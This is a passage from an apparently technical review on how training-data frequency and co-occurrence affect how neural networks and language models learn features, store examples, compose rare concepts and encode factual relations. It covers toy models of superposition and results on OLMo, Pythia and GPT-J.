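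In a more recent test, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on repeated passes through 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. Extra data lowered the loss more in larger models. The usual Chinchilla formula cannot capture this, because it has separate terms for model size and data and so predicts the same reduction at every size. A formula derived from the quantization model can, and its typical error was 0.013, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula. A variant with one more adjustable parameter reduced the error to 0.008. These results support the idea that size and data jointly limit how much a network learns, but a fit to the total loss does not show which skills the network learned or in what order.

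### When one skill depends on another

The domino effect contradicts the assumption that learning time is proportional to 1/p. If frequencies are far apart and the network learns one skill at a time at a constant speed, the nth skill takes n times as long to learn as the first. For α = 2, the 100th skill is 10,000 times rarer than the first, so the quantization model predicts that it takes 10,000 times as long to learn. The domino account predicts that it takes only 100 times as long.

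Liu and colleagues compared the two predictions using the artificial problem with 500 subtasks. With the best settings of Adam, the loss fell with training steps at a rate mostly between the two predicted rates. Neither account, as it stands, works for language, because both predict no power-law improvement if skills follow Zipf's law with α = 1.

Dependence between skills is a more basic objection, since it can change the order of learning as well as the speed. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on three equally frequent tasks. The first was to tell whether the number of ones in bits 1 and 2 was odd or even, the second did the same for bits 3 and 4, and the third for all four bits. The network began to make progress on the third task only after it had mastered the first two. To check whether this was just because a four-bit task is harder, they replaced the third task with one that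 used four different bits. The network learned the replacement much later than it had learned the original, which indicates that it had been reusing its answers to the first two tasks.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a chain of three skills in which each skill after the first required the one before it. The first skill was the rarest and the third the most common, yet the simulated network learned the rarest skill first. They had built the dependence between skills into the equations, so the simulation shows that dependence can override frequency but not how often it does.

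Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine the two influences in one formula:

learning time ∝ κ/p.

Here p is the share of examples that need the skill, and κ is the difficulty of learning it given the skills the network already has. For example, a network that has to compute x⁸ on every input might still learn to square numbers first, because it can then compute x⁸ by squaring three times. By this formula, a skill that is 10 times rarer than another but 20 times easier takes half as long to learn.

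Among 64 tasks of the same complexity, the network usually learned the more frequent ones sooner (the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80). Frequency alone did not determine the order when some tasks, the children, combined the answer to a parent task with a new calculation. The network learned the parents first when questions about children were 1.1 times as common as questions about parents, but it learned most of the children first when they were five times as common, apparently by solving them directly instead of building on the parents.

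Data frequencies can therefore affect which calculation a network learns for a task as well as when it learns the task. The evidence for this reversal comes from three training runs on artificial tasks, and Minniti and colleagues have not tested their account on natural language. In a language model, κ is also unknown for nearly every concept, so it is easier to use the formula to explain an order of learning after the fact than to predict it.

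### Storing examples instead of features

Most of the toy models in earlier sections draw new inputs at every step, so no input is used twice. A network trained on a fixed set of examples can also memorize them. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, using the storage model of Elhage and colleagues.

The inputs had 10,000 equally important features, each with a frequency of 0.001, so about 10 were active at once. The models compressed each input, scaled to length 1, into two dimensions. Each model trained for 50,000 steps on a fixed set of examples, using the whole set at every step.

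When the model was trained on few examples, the feature vectors looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon, with one corner per example. The model represented each example as if it were a feature. This works because the examples are like extremely sparse features. Only one is ever present at a time, and two inputs with 10 active features out of 10,000 rarely have any in common.

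The polygon can have many corners because the ReLU and the bias separate them. With 30 examples, neighboring corners are 12 degrees apart. If each hidden vector has a squared length of about 46, its dot product is about 46 with itself and 45 with each neighbor. The bias subtracts 45 and the ReLU sets negative results to 0, which leaves about 1 for the correct example and 0 for the others. In principle, a model with unlimited numerical precision could store any number of examples this way, provided the examples are at right angles.

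With many examples, five of the 10,000 features instead formed a pentagon, and the model largely ignored the rest. With an intermediate number of examples, neither the features nor the examples had a clear arrangement, and the loss on new inputs rose before it fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Because every input has length 1, a model that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1. At the peak, the trained models did slightly worse, with a loss of about 1.01.

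Two outside researchers repeated the work and published their results with the paper. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent again with a tenth as many features, with other loss functions and with an added ReLU between the layers. Adam Jermyn found the same sequence of arrangements, but general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the peak loss was as high as 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor Henighan and colleagues could explain these differences.

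Jermyn then tested what determines the dataset size at which general features appear. It depended on sparsity but not on weight decay, and the transition came when the dataset contained each feature roughly 10 times. A feature with a frequency of 0.001 would therefore need about 10,000 examples, and one with a frequency of 0.00001 about a million. This is probably because a network must see a feature in several different combinations before it can distinguish the feature from the inputs that contain it. The pattern was less clean in models with more hidden dimensions. All features within a model were also equally common, so the result does not directly cover a rare feature among common ones.

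Later preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) changed the interpretation of the transition. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained the same kind of model with a range of learning rates and found that the disorder in the middle came from failed optimization. Storing examples gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and learning general features gave a lower loss beyond that. Between about 1,000 and 500,000 examples, the best models stored clusters of examples with features in common.

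At a frequency of 0.001, each feature appears about 500 times in 500,000 examples, not 10. The figure of 10 therefore describes when one particular training procedure found general features, and better optimization on the training set would have delayed them. It is risky to apply either figure to language models, because they have far more dimensions and see much of their data only once or a few times.

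Jermyn also tested repetition by including copies of one example in a dataset of 30,000. In a run with five copies, the model stored four general features and the repeated example in place of a fifth. Two or three copies had no such effect. A rough count makes this plausible. The squared lengths of all 30,000 inputs add up to 30,000, so each of the 10,000 features accounts for about 3 on average, while five copies of one example account for 5. If a rare concept appears in the data mainly through copies of a single document, a network might likewise store the document instead of the concept.

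## Concepts that occur together, and rare concepts built from common ones

Most of the toy models described so far draw each feature independently, but concepts in text depend on one another. "Is a recipe" and "lists ingredients" usually occur together, while "in French" and "in Welsh" rarely do. These dependencies affect which features can share a dimension with little interference. They also let a network identify a rare concept from several common ones, without a separate direction for the rare concept.

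### Interference depends on joint frequency

In the earlier model with two features and one dimension, suppose both features are equally important and each has a frequency of 0.1. Let q be the probability that both are active. The loss is q/3 for the opposed pair and 0.1/3 − q/4 for the aligned solution. Ignoring one feature gives a loss of 0.031 for any q.

| How the features occur | q | Opposite directions | Same direction | One ignored |
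|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Independently | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Always together | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.031 |

The best arrangement changes from row to row, although both frequencies stay the same. Giving the two features opposite directions produces the lowest loss when they coincide in less than 4/7 (57%) of their occurrences. Above that, merging them is better. Two features with a frequency of 0.001 that always occur together coincide as often as two independent features with a frequency of 0.032, so rarity alone does not keep interference low. Studies of factual knowledge similarly count how often a subject and an object appear in the same text, as well as how often each appears.

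### Correlated and anti-correlated features

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on sets of features at both extremes of correlation. In a correlated set, all features were active on the same inputs but with independent strengths, as fur, ears and eyes might be in pictures of animals. In an anti-correlated set, only one feature could be active at a time.

With two dimensions and two anti-correlated pairs, the members of each pair pointed in opposite directions, as expected from the table. With two correlated pairs, the members of each pair were at right angles, so each feature shared its dimension with one from the other pair. Three correlated pairs are too many for this arrangement, and the six features instead formed a hexagon with partners side by side, which six independent features do not do. Positive interference from a partner does less harm than usual because both features are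 active at the same time.

A larger model, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, also placed the features within each set almost at right angles, although the model as a whole was in superposition. If language models do the same, researchers could study them on a narrow kind of text as if each feature in that text had its own dimension.

Elhage and colleagues then varied the frequency of the features in the hexagon. Up to a frequency of about 0.05, all six kept their own directions. Between 0.05 and 0.15 one pair merged into a single direction, between 0.15 and 0.2 two pairs did, and from 0.25 to 0.5 all three did. A merged direction encodes the sum of the two features' strengths but loses the difference. If "fur" and "ears" merged this way, a probe could detect both but could not distinguish them. A concept that nearly always accompanies another may therefore lack a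 separate direction even if it is common.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used the same model on data with real correlations. The features were 10,000 common words, and each input recorded which of them appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. The direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", so when both words were present, the interference made the readout of "Christmas" more accurate. When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly canceled out.

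Related words formed clusters in a layer of width 200. The clusters faded at a width of 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Their explanation is that the layer can use smaller weights if it relies on correlations between words. If 10,000 words each have a vector of length 1, the squared weights sum to 10,000, but if the layer projects the input onto its 200 main directions of variation, they sum to only 200. The projection is accurate only if those directions capture most of the variation. As the layer became wider, the months moved to nearly right angles while Roman numerals still overlapped, so different groups of related words can stop overlapping at different widths.

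### Features that matter at different times

The blog post *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tests whether two features can share space with less loss if they are never important at the same time. Its model had 20 independent features and 10 dimensions. Only errors on the first ten features counted toward the loss for inputs labeled "comedy", and only errors on the other ten counted for inputs labeled "tragedy".

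This made no visible difference. The models represented about 16 to 18 features, as they did with fixed importance, and features overlapped within each group as readily as between groups. Setting the unimportant features to zero instead made the two groups anti-correlated, and the model then represented all 20 features with no overlaps within either group.

This is because a feature still causes interference when it is unimportant. If "repetition" matters only in comedies and "exclamation marks" only in tragedies, exclamation marks in a comedy still distort the readout of repetition. Since the comedy or tragedy label is independent of the features, the average loss is the same as if every feature had a fixed, lower importance.

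A network could avoid the problem by representing narrower features, such as "repetition in a comedy" and "exclamation marks in a tragedy", which never coincide. Training on these narrower features produced a lower loss, but the original model could not construct them because its input did not reveal the label. Real text usually does reveal its genre, so a language model might split one human concept into several context-specific features. The post did not test whether a network learns to do this.

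### How co-occurrence arranges related concepts

WordNet, a database of English, links each concept to more general ones: an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words close together in this tree co-occur more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They measured the excess as

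M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words and Pᵢⱼ is the probability that they occur near each other. M is zero for independent words. On average it fell roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words, from about 0.57 at one link to 0.17 at two on the fitted curve.

These values largely determine the vectors that word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, assigns to words. The method keeps the strongest patterns in M, one for each dimension. Nava and Wyart prove that in a regular tree, the strongest patterns separate broad branches first, then finer ones. For the seven words "organism", "plant", "animal", "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the fitted curve gives a strength (eigenvalue) of about 3.5 for the pattern common to all seven, 2.7 for the split between plants and animals, and 1.8 each for the splits between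 flower and tree and between bird and fish. With only two dimensions, the vectors would separate plants from animals but not birds from fish.

To test this, they sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted patterns with word2vec vectors and with the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Both sets of vectors matched the predictions far better than they did after the words were shuffled.

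They also repeated a test by Park and colleagues, who had found that the difference between the vectors for a specific concept and its parent, such as "bird" and "animal", is nearly at right angles to the parent's vector. Park and colleagues give a functional explanation, that changing "bird" to "fish" should not change whether the text is about an animal. Vectors calculated from co-occurrence alone showed almost the same pattern, so the right angles are not good evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. The theory does not cover how transformers (the usual architecture of language models) learn, and the tests excluded words with several meanings.

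If the account is right, a word like "owl" gets much of its vector from patterns it shares with the words for other birds and animals. The network can learn these patterns from far more text than the passages that mention owls.

### Rare concepts without a direction of their own

Sharing can go further, so that common features identify a rare concept entirely. Consider the Amazon river dolphin, a large pink animal that lives in rivers. Suppose that a layer has directions for "pink", "large" and "river", at right angles, and that each feature is either 0 or 1. A single neuron in the next layer can compute

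ReLU(pink + large + river − 2),

which is 1 when all three are active and 0 otherwise. The first layer then needs no direction for the dolphin. With 10 colors, 5 sizes and 20 habitats, 35 directions can describe 1,000 kinds of animal.

A combination of common features can identify a rare concept only if that combination seldom occurs for other reasons. Suppose "pink" and "river" each have a frequency of 0.01, "large" has a frequency of 0.05, and the three are independent. They then occur together by chance five times per million inputs. If a pink river dolphin appears once per million inputs, five out of six detections are false. Adding a fourth independent feature, "mammal", with a frequency of 0.02 reduces chance matches to 0.1 per million, and about 91% of detections are then correct.

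A separate direction for the dolphin would lower the loss only where the dolphin's attributes do not already predict the text, such as where its local name, "boto", comes next. Whether the direction is worth the space depends on how frequent and important these cases are. The dolphin's frequency alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can recognize it.

Composition can be ambiguous, since a passage about a flamingo and a large boat on a river activates the same three features as one about the dolphin. It also competes with superposition for space, as Olah (2023) points out in *Distributed Representations*. Four on-off neurons have 16 states, so they can store four features that combine freely, or 16 colored shapes if only one shape ever appears at a time. Sparse features fall between these two cases.

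In Prieto and colleagues' model of words in real text, "Beatles" was too rare to have a nearly independent dimension, and the model hardly recovered it when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, however, the model explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present, because words that often accompany it raised its readout. A negative bias limited false detections in similar passages without the word.

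Tests of CLIP models, which match images with captions, give mixed evidence on how well larger networks combine learned concepts. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested models on images and captions that combined objects never seen together in training. The models found the right image for a caption about as often as they did for familiar combinations. Their success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies, so a rare object limited performance even when the other was common. For example, a pair in which one object was seen a million times and the other 100 times would be expected to do about as well as a pair in which each was seen 10,000 times.

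Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a larger effect of the combination itself. They generated 200,000 images that each showed an object alongside another concept, and measured how typical each pair was by comparing how often it occurred in the training captions with how often it would by chance. Accuracy at recognizing the object was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% most unusual pairs than for the 5% most typical. Larger models narrowed a gap of 14.8 points only slightly, to 13.4. The earlier test involved finding an image that matches a caption, while this one involved recognizing one object next to another. Together they suggest that CLIP can combine familiar objects, but less reliably when the combination is unusual.

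Some evidence also suggests that frequent combinations gain their own representation. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, trained probes to recognize "up" as an ordinary preposition and applied them to phrases such as "pick up". In the language model OLMo-3 7B and three smaller models, "up" resembled the preposition less in more frequent phrases. This effect persisted when the probes also learned from words like "cup" and "puppy", which makes a difference in meaning a less likely explanation. A low probe score shows that the representation of "up" has changed, but not that the phrase has a dedicated direction.

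*Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation, in which the most frequent meanings followed the general rules of an artificial language less closely than rarer ones did.

### Telling composition from a dedicated direction

If a network represents "red square" purely by adding "red" and "square", the difference between a red square and a red circle should equal the difference between a blue square and a blue circle. Any part of the representation that is specific to the combination is called an interaction. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that in a symmetric case the cosine between the two differences is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the strength of the interaction relative to that of shape. The cosine is 1 for pure composition and 0.6 if the interaction is a quarter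 as strong as shape. Another way to test for an interaction is to train a probe for shape on red objects and apply it to blue ones, because the probe fails more often when the interaction is strong.

A small interaction is weak evidence of a dedicated direction. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial languages and split each word's representation into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class and an interaction between the two. Even when the language contained no interaction, networks with a ReLU had a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In the widest layers, this interaction typically made up about 0.6% of the representation. The same method found an interaction in all six pretrained language models tested, and it grew in later layers.

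For a concept with several attributes, researchers can instead try to predict its vector from those attributes. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) describes a test that leaves out one item, estimates attribute vectors from the others, and adds them to predict the missing item's vector. For the dolphin, a prediction close to the actual vector would suggest composition. If the prediction left a large remainder, researchers could remove that remainder from the activations and check whether the model still distinguished the dolphin from other large pink things in rivers. If the model lost only this ability, that would be good evidence for a dedicated direction.

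Finding a sparse autoencoder direction for the dolphin would not show that the network represents it as a single concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a first one, and it split a direction for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They explain that a large autoencoder can learn "blue square" even if the network represents "blue" and "square" separately, because the penalty on active directions favors using one instead of two. Conversely, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that "yellow head" and "yellow throat" may share a single direction for "yellow".

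### Does a decodable combination count as a feature?

Some researchers would call the dolphin a feature in either case. Prieto and colleagues, for example, count a yes-or-no property as one kind of feature if a linear classifier can recover it with low error. The dolphin can meet this standard without a dedicated direction, because the sum of "pink", "large" and "river" is 3 when all three are present and at most 2 otherwise.

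Olah objects to inferring features from probes. In a code with one neuron for each colored shape, a probe can detect "red" by adding up the activations of the neurons for all the red shapes. Olah does not think such a code has a "red" feature, because the probe itself combines the information.

The broad definition is enough for detecting a concept, provided that the probe also works on new kinds of text. It is less useful for changing the model's behavior, because subtracting the combined direction for the dolphin would also weaken "pink", "large" and "river" everywhere else. The choice of definition also affects estimates of how many features fit in a layer. The 1,000 kinds of animal need only 35 directions, so counting each kind as an independent feature would greatly overstate the space required.

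The narrower definition is more useful for studying the effect of frequency. Under the broad one, a network could represent the dolphin without ever encountering it, as long as the dolphin's attributes were common. The number of passages about dolphins can help predict whether the network gives the dolphin its own direction, but not whether it could reconstruct the concept from other knowledge if developers removed all those passages.

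## What language models show about frequency and internal representation

To study frequency in a language model, researchers have to count occurrences in up to trillions of tokens of text and then test indirectly whether the model represents what they counted. Most of the evidence concerns the few models whose training data is public. It is also mostly observational, meaning researchers compared things that happened to be common with things that happened to be rare.

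### One linear map for a factual relation

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations. A relation links a subject to an object, as "has the capital" links France to Paris. When a model completes "The capital of France is", the information about France passes through many layers before "Paris" comes out. For some relations, a single linear map approximates this whole computation:

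o ≈ βWs + b.

Here s is the activation vector on the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the next token. The same matrix W, constant vector b and scaling number β apply to every subject in the relation, so the map that takes France to Paris should also take Japan to Tokyo.

Merullo and colleagues obtained each map from only eight examples, using a method by Hernandez and colleagues. For each example, the method calculates the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average difference between o and the Jacobian times s. Maps built this way tend to respond too weakly to the subject, and β corrects for that.

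There are two tests of a map. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map leads to the same next token as the full model. It can be high for a trivial reason, because a model early in training may give the same answer to every question, which is easy to imitate. Merullo and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the second test, causality, which is an intervention. Suppose the model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and the researchers want it to answer "guitar", as it does for Cat Stevens. Running the map backward gives the necessary change to the subject's vector:

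s′ = s + W⁺(o′ − o),

where o′ is the final vector for Cat Stevens and W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. Causality is the share of such edits that change the model's answer to the intended one. A high score shows that the model's output depends on the subject's vector in the way the map describes.

### Counting co-occurrences in training batches

The study began with 25 relations, such as countries and their currencies, companies and their chief executives, and people and their mothers. Together they contain 10,488 different subjects and objects. Merullo and colleagues excluded one relation, landmarks and their continents, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

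They tested OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, whose training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training) are public, and the older GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they reconstructed the training batches, about 2 trillion tokens in all, and counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence, the fixed-length stretch of text processed at once. The counts followed the order of training, so they could compare each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, with the data used up to that point. GPT-J's batches were not available, so they counted co-occurrences within whole documents instead. The two methods gave nearly the same results on the OLMo data.

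Two terms can appear together in a text that doesn't state the fact connecting them. For example, a report about a football match may mention both "France" and "Paris" without saying how they are related. The pair also counts equally toward "country and capital" and "country and largest city". Still, Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work in which co-occurrence was a fairly accurate proxy for mentions of a fact.

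### Correlations and thresholds

Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences per subject–object pair (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59). This is plausible, since a passage that mentions France without Paris does little to train the model to connect the two.

Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear when its causality is above 0.9. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs co-occurred at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The smallest model, OLMo-1B, needed the most co-occurrences, which fits the toy models, where larger networks represent rarer features. However, three models are too few to establish the effect of size.

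Relations that had passed the co-occurrence threshold were likely to have a good linear map, with little difference between those that passed it early in training and those that passed it late. The count and the amount of training rise together for any single relation, but relations differ enough in frequency to separate the two effects. If a relation's pairs reach 1,000 co-occurrences within the first 41 billion tokens, each pair appears once in 41 million tokens on average. A relation that takes the full 2 trillion tokens to reach that count is about 49 times rarer. In the simplest learning curve described earlier, a feature also needs a fixed number of occurrences, however far apart they are.

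A model can recall facts without encoding them in this form. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples first, but the relation's causality was only 44%. Each star co-occurred with its constellation about 21 times on average in the full dataset. At some checkpoints, causality was higher than accuracy. For foods and their countries of origin, causality reached 65% while accuracy was still 42%. By the end of training, accuracy and causality differed by 11 percentage points or less on average.

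Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression model to estimate training-data frequencies from the quality of the linear maps and the probabilities of the correct answers. They tested it on relations left out of its training. About 70% of its estimates of how often an object occurs were within a factor of ten of the true count. Without the information about the maps, accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower. A version fitted on OLMo-7B also worked on GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for always predicting the average.

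Individual estimates could be far off. The estimate for Boötes, the constellation of the star Arcturus, was 974,550 occurrences, but the true count was 2,817. Merullo and colleagues also tested estimates of how often a particular subject and object occur together, and on OLMo-7B these were hardly better than guessing the average. The correlation of 0.82 compares whole relations, so we may be able to infer much less from it about single facts.

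### How far the correlation reaches

Merullo and colleagues say that they cannot draw causal conclusions, because that would require retraining models on altered data. Common relations differ from rare ones in other ways that could matter. For example, relations about countries involve well-known names and few possible answers, while relations about celebrities' parents involve long names that begin with common first names. The sample is also small, at 24 relations, and eight checkpoints of one model are not independent tests.

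The thresholds are averages over a relation, so they don't measure how many exposures a single fact needs. If one pair out of 100 co-occurs 100,000 times and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1,000. The thresholds are also not strict minimums. According to the abstract, linear maps form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, although the conclusion states that frequencies below it will not yield them. The abstract's wording is more cautious and fits what the data can support, which is that a high count makes a good map very likely.

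The result may also hold only for facts about named things. For eight commonsense relations, such as fruits and their outside colors, the correlation with co-occurrence fell to 0.42. Co-occurrence counts are a poorer measure for these relations because a text can explain what historians do without containing both "researching history" and "historian".

A newer test gives a weaker result for facts as well. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and compared the maps' faithfulness with document counts from the model's training data. They used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the relations.

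| Measure | Merullo and colleagues (causality) | Rohweder and colleagues (faithfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject alone | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object alone | 0.59 | 0.57 |

This was not a strict replication, because the model, the relations, the counts and the measure of quality all differed. Faithfulness can be high even when the answers are uninformative. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's next token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always led to this word would score well. With 28 relations, a correlation of 0.46 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so it is unclear whether object frequency is the better predictor. Still, the newer numbers are a reason not to treat 0.82 as a general constant.

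Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor of faithfulness that uses neither frequency nor the relation. They placed each subject in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", ranked words by how strongly the subject's activations favored them, and noted how high the model's answer to the real question ranked. This correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. They conclude that a relation has a good linear map when the subject's activations already strongly favor the answer, even without the question. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the city's country in 96% of cases, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father in only 11%.

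An object might be prominent because it often co-occurs with the subject, though the data do not show this directly. If this were the whole explanation, the share of a subject's documents that also mention the object should predict faithfulness especially well, but the correlation was only 0.45.

### What a linear map leaves open

The toy models predict how much space a feature such as "France" gets, whereas a linear map for a relation shows whether a language model can get from "France" to "Paris" by a simple rule. A model could have clear directions for Arcturus and Boötes and still lack a simple rule that connects stars with constellations. The thresholds of Merullo and colleagues therefore do not measure how many exposures a concept needs to get its own direction.

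The maps may not even be specific to their relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, took the map for each of 47 relations and applied it to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps gave the correct answer for more than 70% of another relation's subjects. Relations that shared maps often involved the same broad property, such as gender or the country that a capital city or dish belongs to. Christ and colleagues also replaced the 47 matrices, which contain about 788 million numbers, with a shared model of less than one million numbers that gave more correct answers than the original method. On this account, a good map for "capital city of" partly reflects a general representation of countries, which a model can learn from far more text than the passages that mention capitals.

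A linear map that performs poorly is also weak evidence that linear structure is missing. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps to more examples per relation and used them to predict the answer's output vector instead of the final hidden state. They found a linear encoding of these output vectors, although earlier work with the Jacobian method had reported none. Their score, which is 1 if the correct answer ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and so on, averaged 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films.

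A model may also encode a concept in a form that no linear readout recovers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a small nonlinear network could read from the activations but a linear readout could not. Adding a single direction to the activations did not steer the model well for these concepts. So when Merullo and colleagues find a low causality score for a rare relation, the model may still represent the relation, with frequency affecting only the form of the representation.

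### Rare words settle later

Words are easier to count than facts, and researchers can follow each word's vector through training. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) found that the first words several language models learned to predict were all among the 3% most frequent, and the last were all among the 15% least frequent.

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, examined the word vectors in 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. They divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups of 100 by frequency. For each group, they calculated the distance between every pair of vectors at each checkpoint and compared the pattern of distances with the pattern at the end of training. A group has settled when the two patterns match.

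The 100 most common words settled first, clearly ahead of even the second most common group. They were also the only group whose final arrangement had no correlation with its starting one. The less common groups kept traces of their random starting positions, much like the toy models that had too little training.

The order reversed when Papadimitriou and Prince rescaled each group's training time by how often its words occur. Less common words moved more per occurrence and needed fewer occurrences to settle. The optimizer could be part of the reason, because Adam takes relatively large steps on weights whose gradients are usually small, and a rare word's gradient is zero in most batches.

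Much of the overall structure of Pythia's vocabulary was in place early in training. The agreement between its word vectors and human ratings of word similarity leveled off within about 10,000 training steps, out of more than 140,000. But the vectors kept moving after that. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the pairs that moved closest together after step 20,000 were mostly rare, often technical nouns and their plurals. They suggest that the model was still learning what these words mean, since a noun and its plural have almost the same meaning.

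The comparison of groups covers only fairly common words. The most common words are mostly grammatical ones such as "the" and "of", so Papadimitriou and Prince cannot tell whether frequency or function makes them settle early. Each word also has its own vector, whereas concepts inside the network share weights, so rare words may lag behind more than rare concepts do.

### When the loss acts on a concept

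Counting how often a concept occurs does not measure how much it matters for prediction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) developed Concept Energy, a measure that better reflects this, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They train a probe for a concept and take the directions it uses. They then calculate the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations, which shows which changes in activation would affect the loss most. Concept Energy is how much of this gradient lies along the probe's directions.

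Suppose a concept's directions make up 1% of the dimensions but contain 8% of the squared gradient. That is 8 times the share expected by chance, so the score is log₂ 8 = 3. A probe can partly succeed by memorizing individual words, so Wang and colleagues also train a control probe on random labels for the same words. If the control's directions also make up 1% of the dimensions but contain 2% of the squared gradient, its score is log₂ 2 = 1, and the Concept Energy is 3 − 1 = 2.

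Researchers tracked 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Some were statistical, such as how common a word is, and others were grammatical or semantic, such as a word's part of speech or whether it names a person or a place. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This suggests that the loss is often most sensitive to a concept shortly before the concept becomes easy for a probe to read.

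However, the order depends on how the peak is defined. The numbers fall to 8 and 7 if the highest peak is used instead of the first, and to 4 in both models if the peak is defined as the point at which half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some of these peaks came long after the probe had stopped improving. The loss may therefore still affect how a model represents a concept after a probe for that concept stops improving.

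Studies can also date the learning of a concept very differently depending on whether they use probes or the model's behavior. In Pythia-410M, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around training step 300, but the model's own choices between correct and incorrect sentences improved fastest around step 1,400.

These experiments do not test the effect of concept frequency. Most of the 12 concepts apply to ordinary words in nearly every sentence, and Wang and colleagues did not compare common concepts with rare ones. Concept Energy also measures only the sensitivity of the loss, so a high value does not prove that the model uses the concept. Applying the measure to concepts of known and very different frequencies could show whether a rare concept appears late because the loss seldom acts on it or because other concepts compete for the same weights.

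### Concepts whose names are easy to count

Text statistics can predict when a model learns simple facts. In a test reported in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), researchers measured before training how strongly single words, pairs and triples in the data favored one answer over an alternative, then used these measurements to predict when the model would permanently come to prefer that answer. On facts not used to fit the predictor, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in training steps, and the predicted curves explained about 78% of the variation in the actual curves.

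The same approach fails for more abstract concepts. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,270 criteria for judging texts, from "joke ends with surprise" to "worldbuilding coherence". One model labels a set of texts by a criterion. A second model sees the labeled texts and writes an instruction that could have produced the labels. The score depends on how well this instruction reproduces the first model's labels on new texts.

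Spangher and colleagues repeated this with 14 models of 1.2 to 73 billion parameters and plotted the score for each criterion against a general index of model capability. They defined the onset of a criterion as the midpoint of the fitted curve. They measured exposure to a criterion by counting how often the words in its name, and each pair of neighboring words in the name, occur in Dolma, the public dataset behind the first OLMo models.

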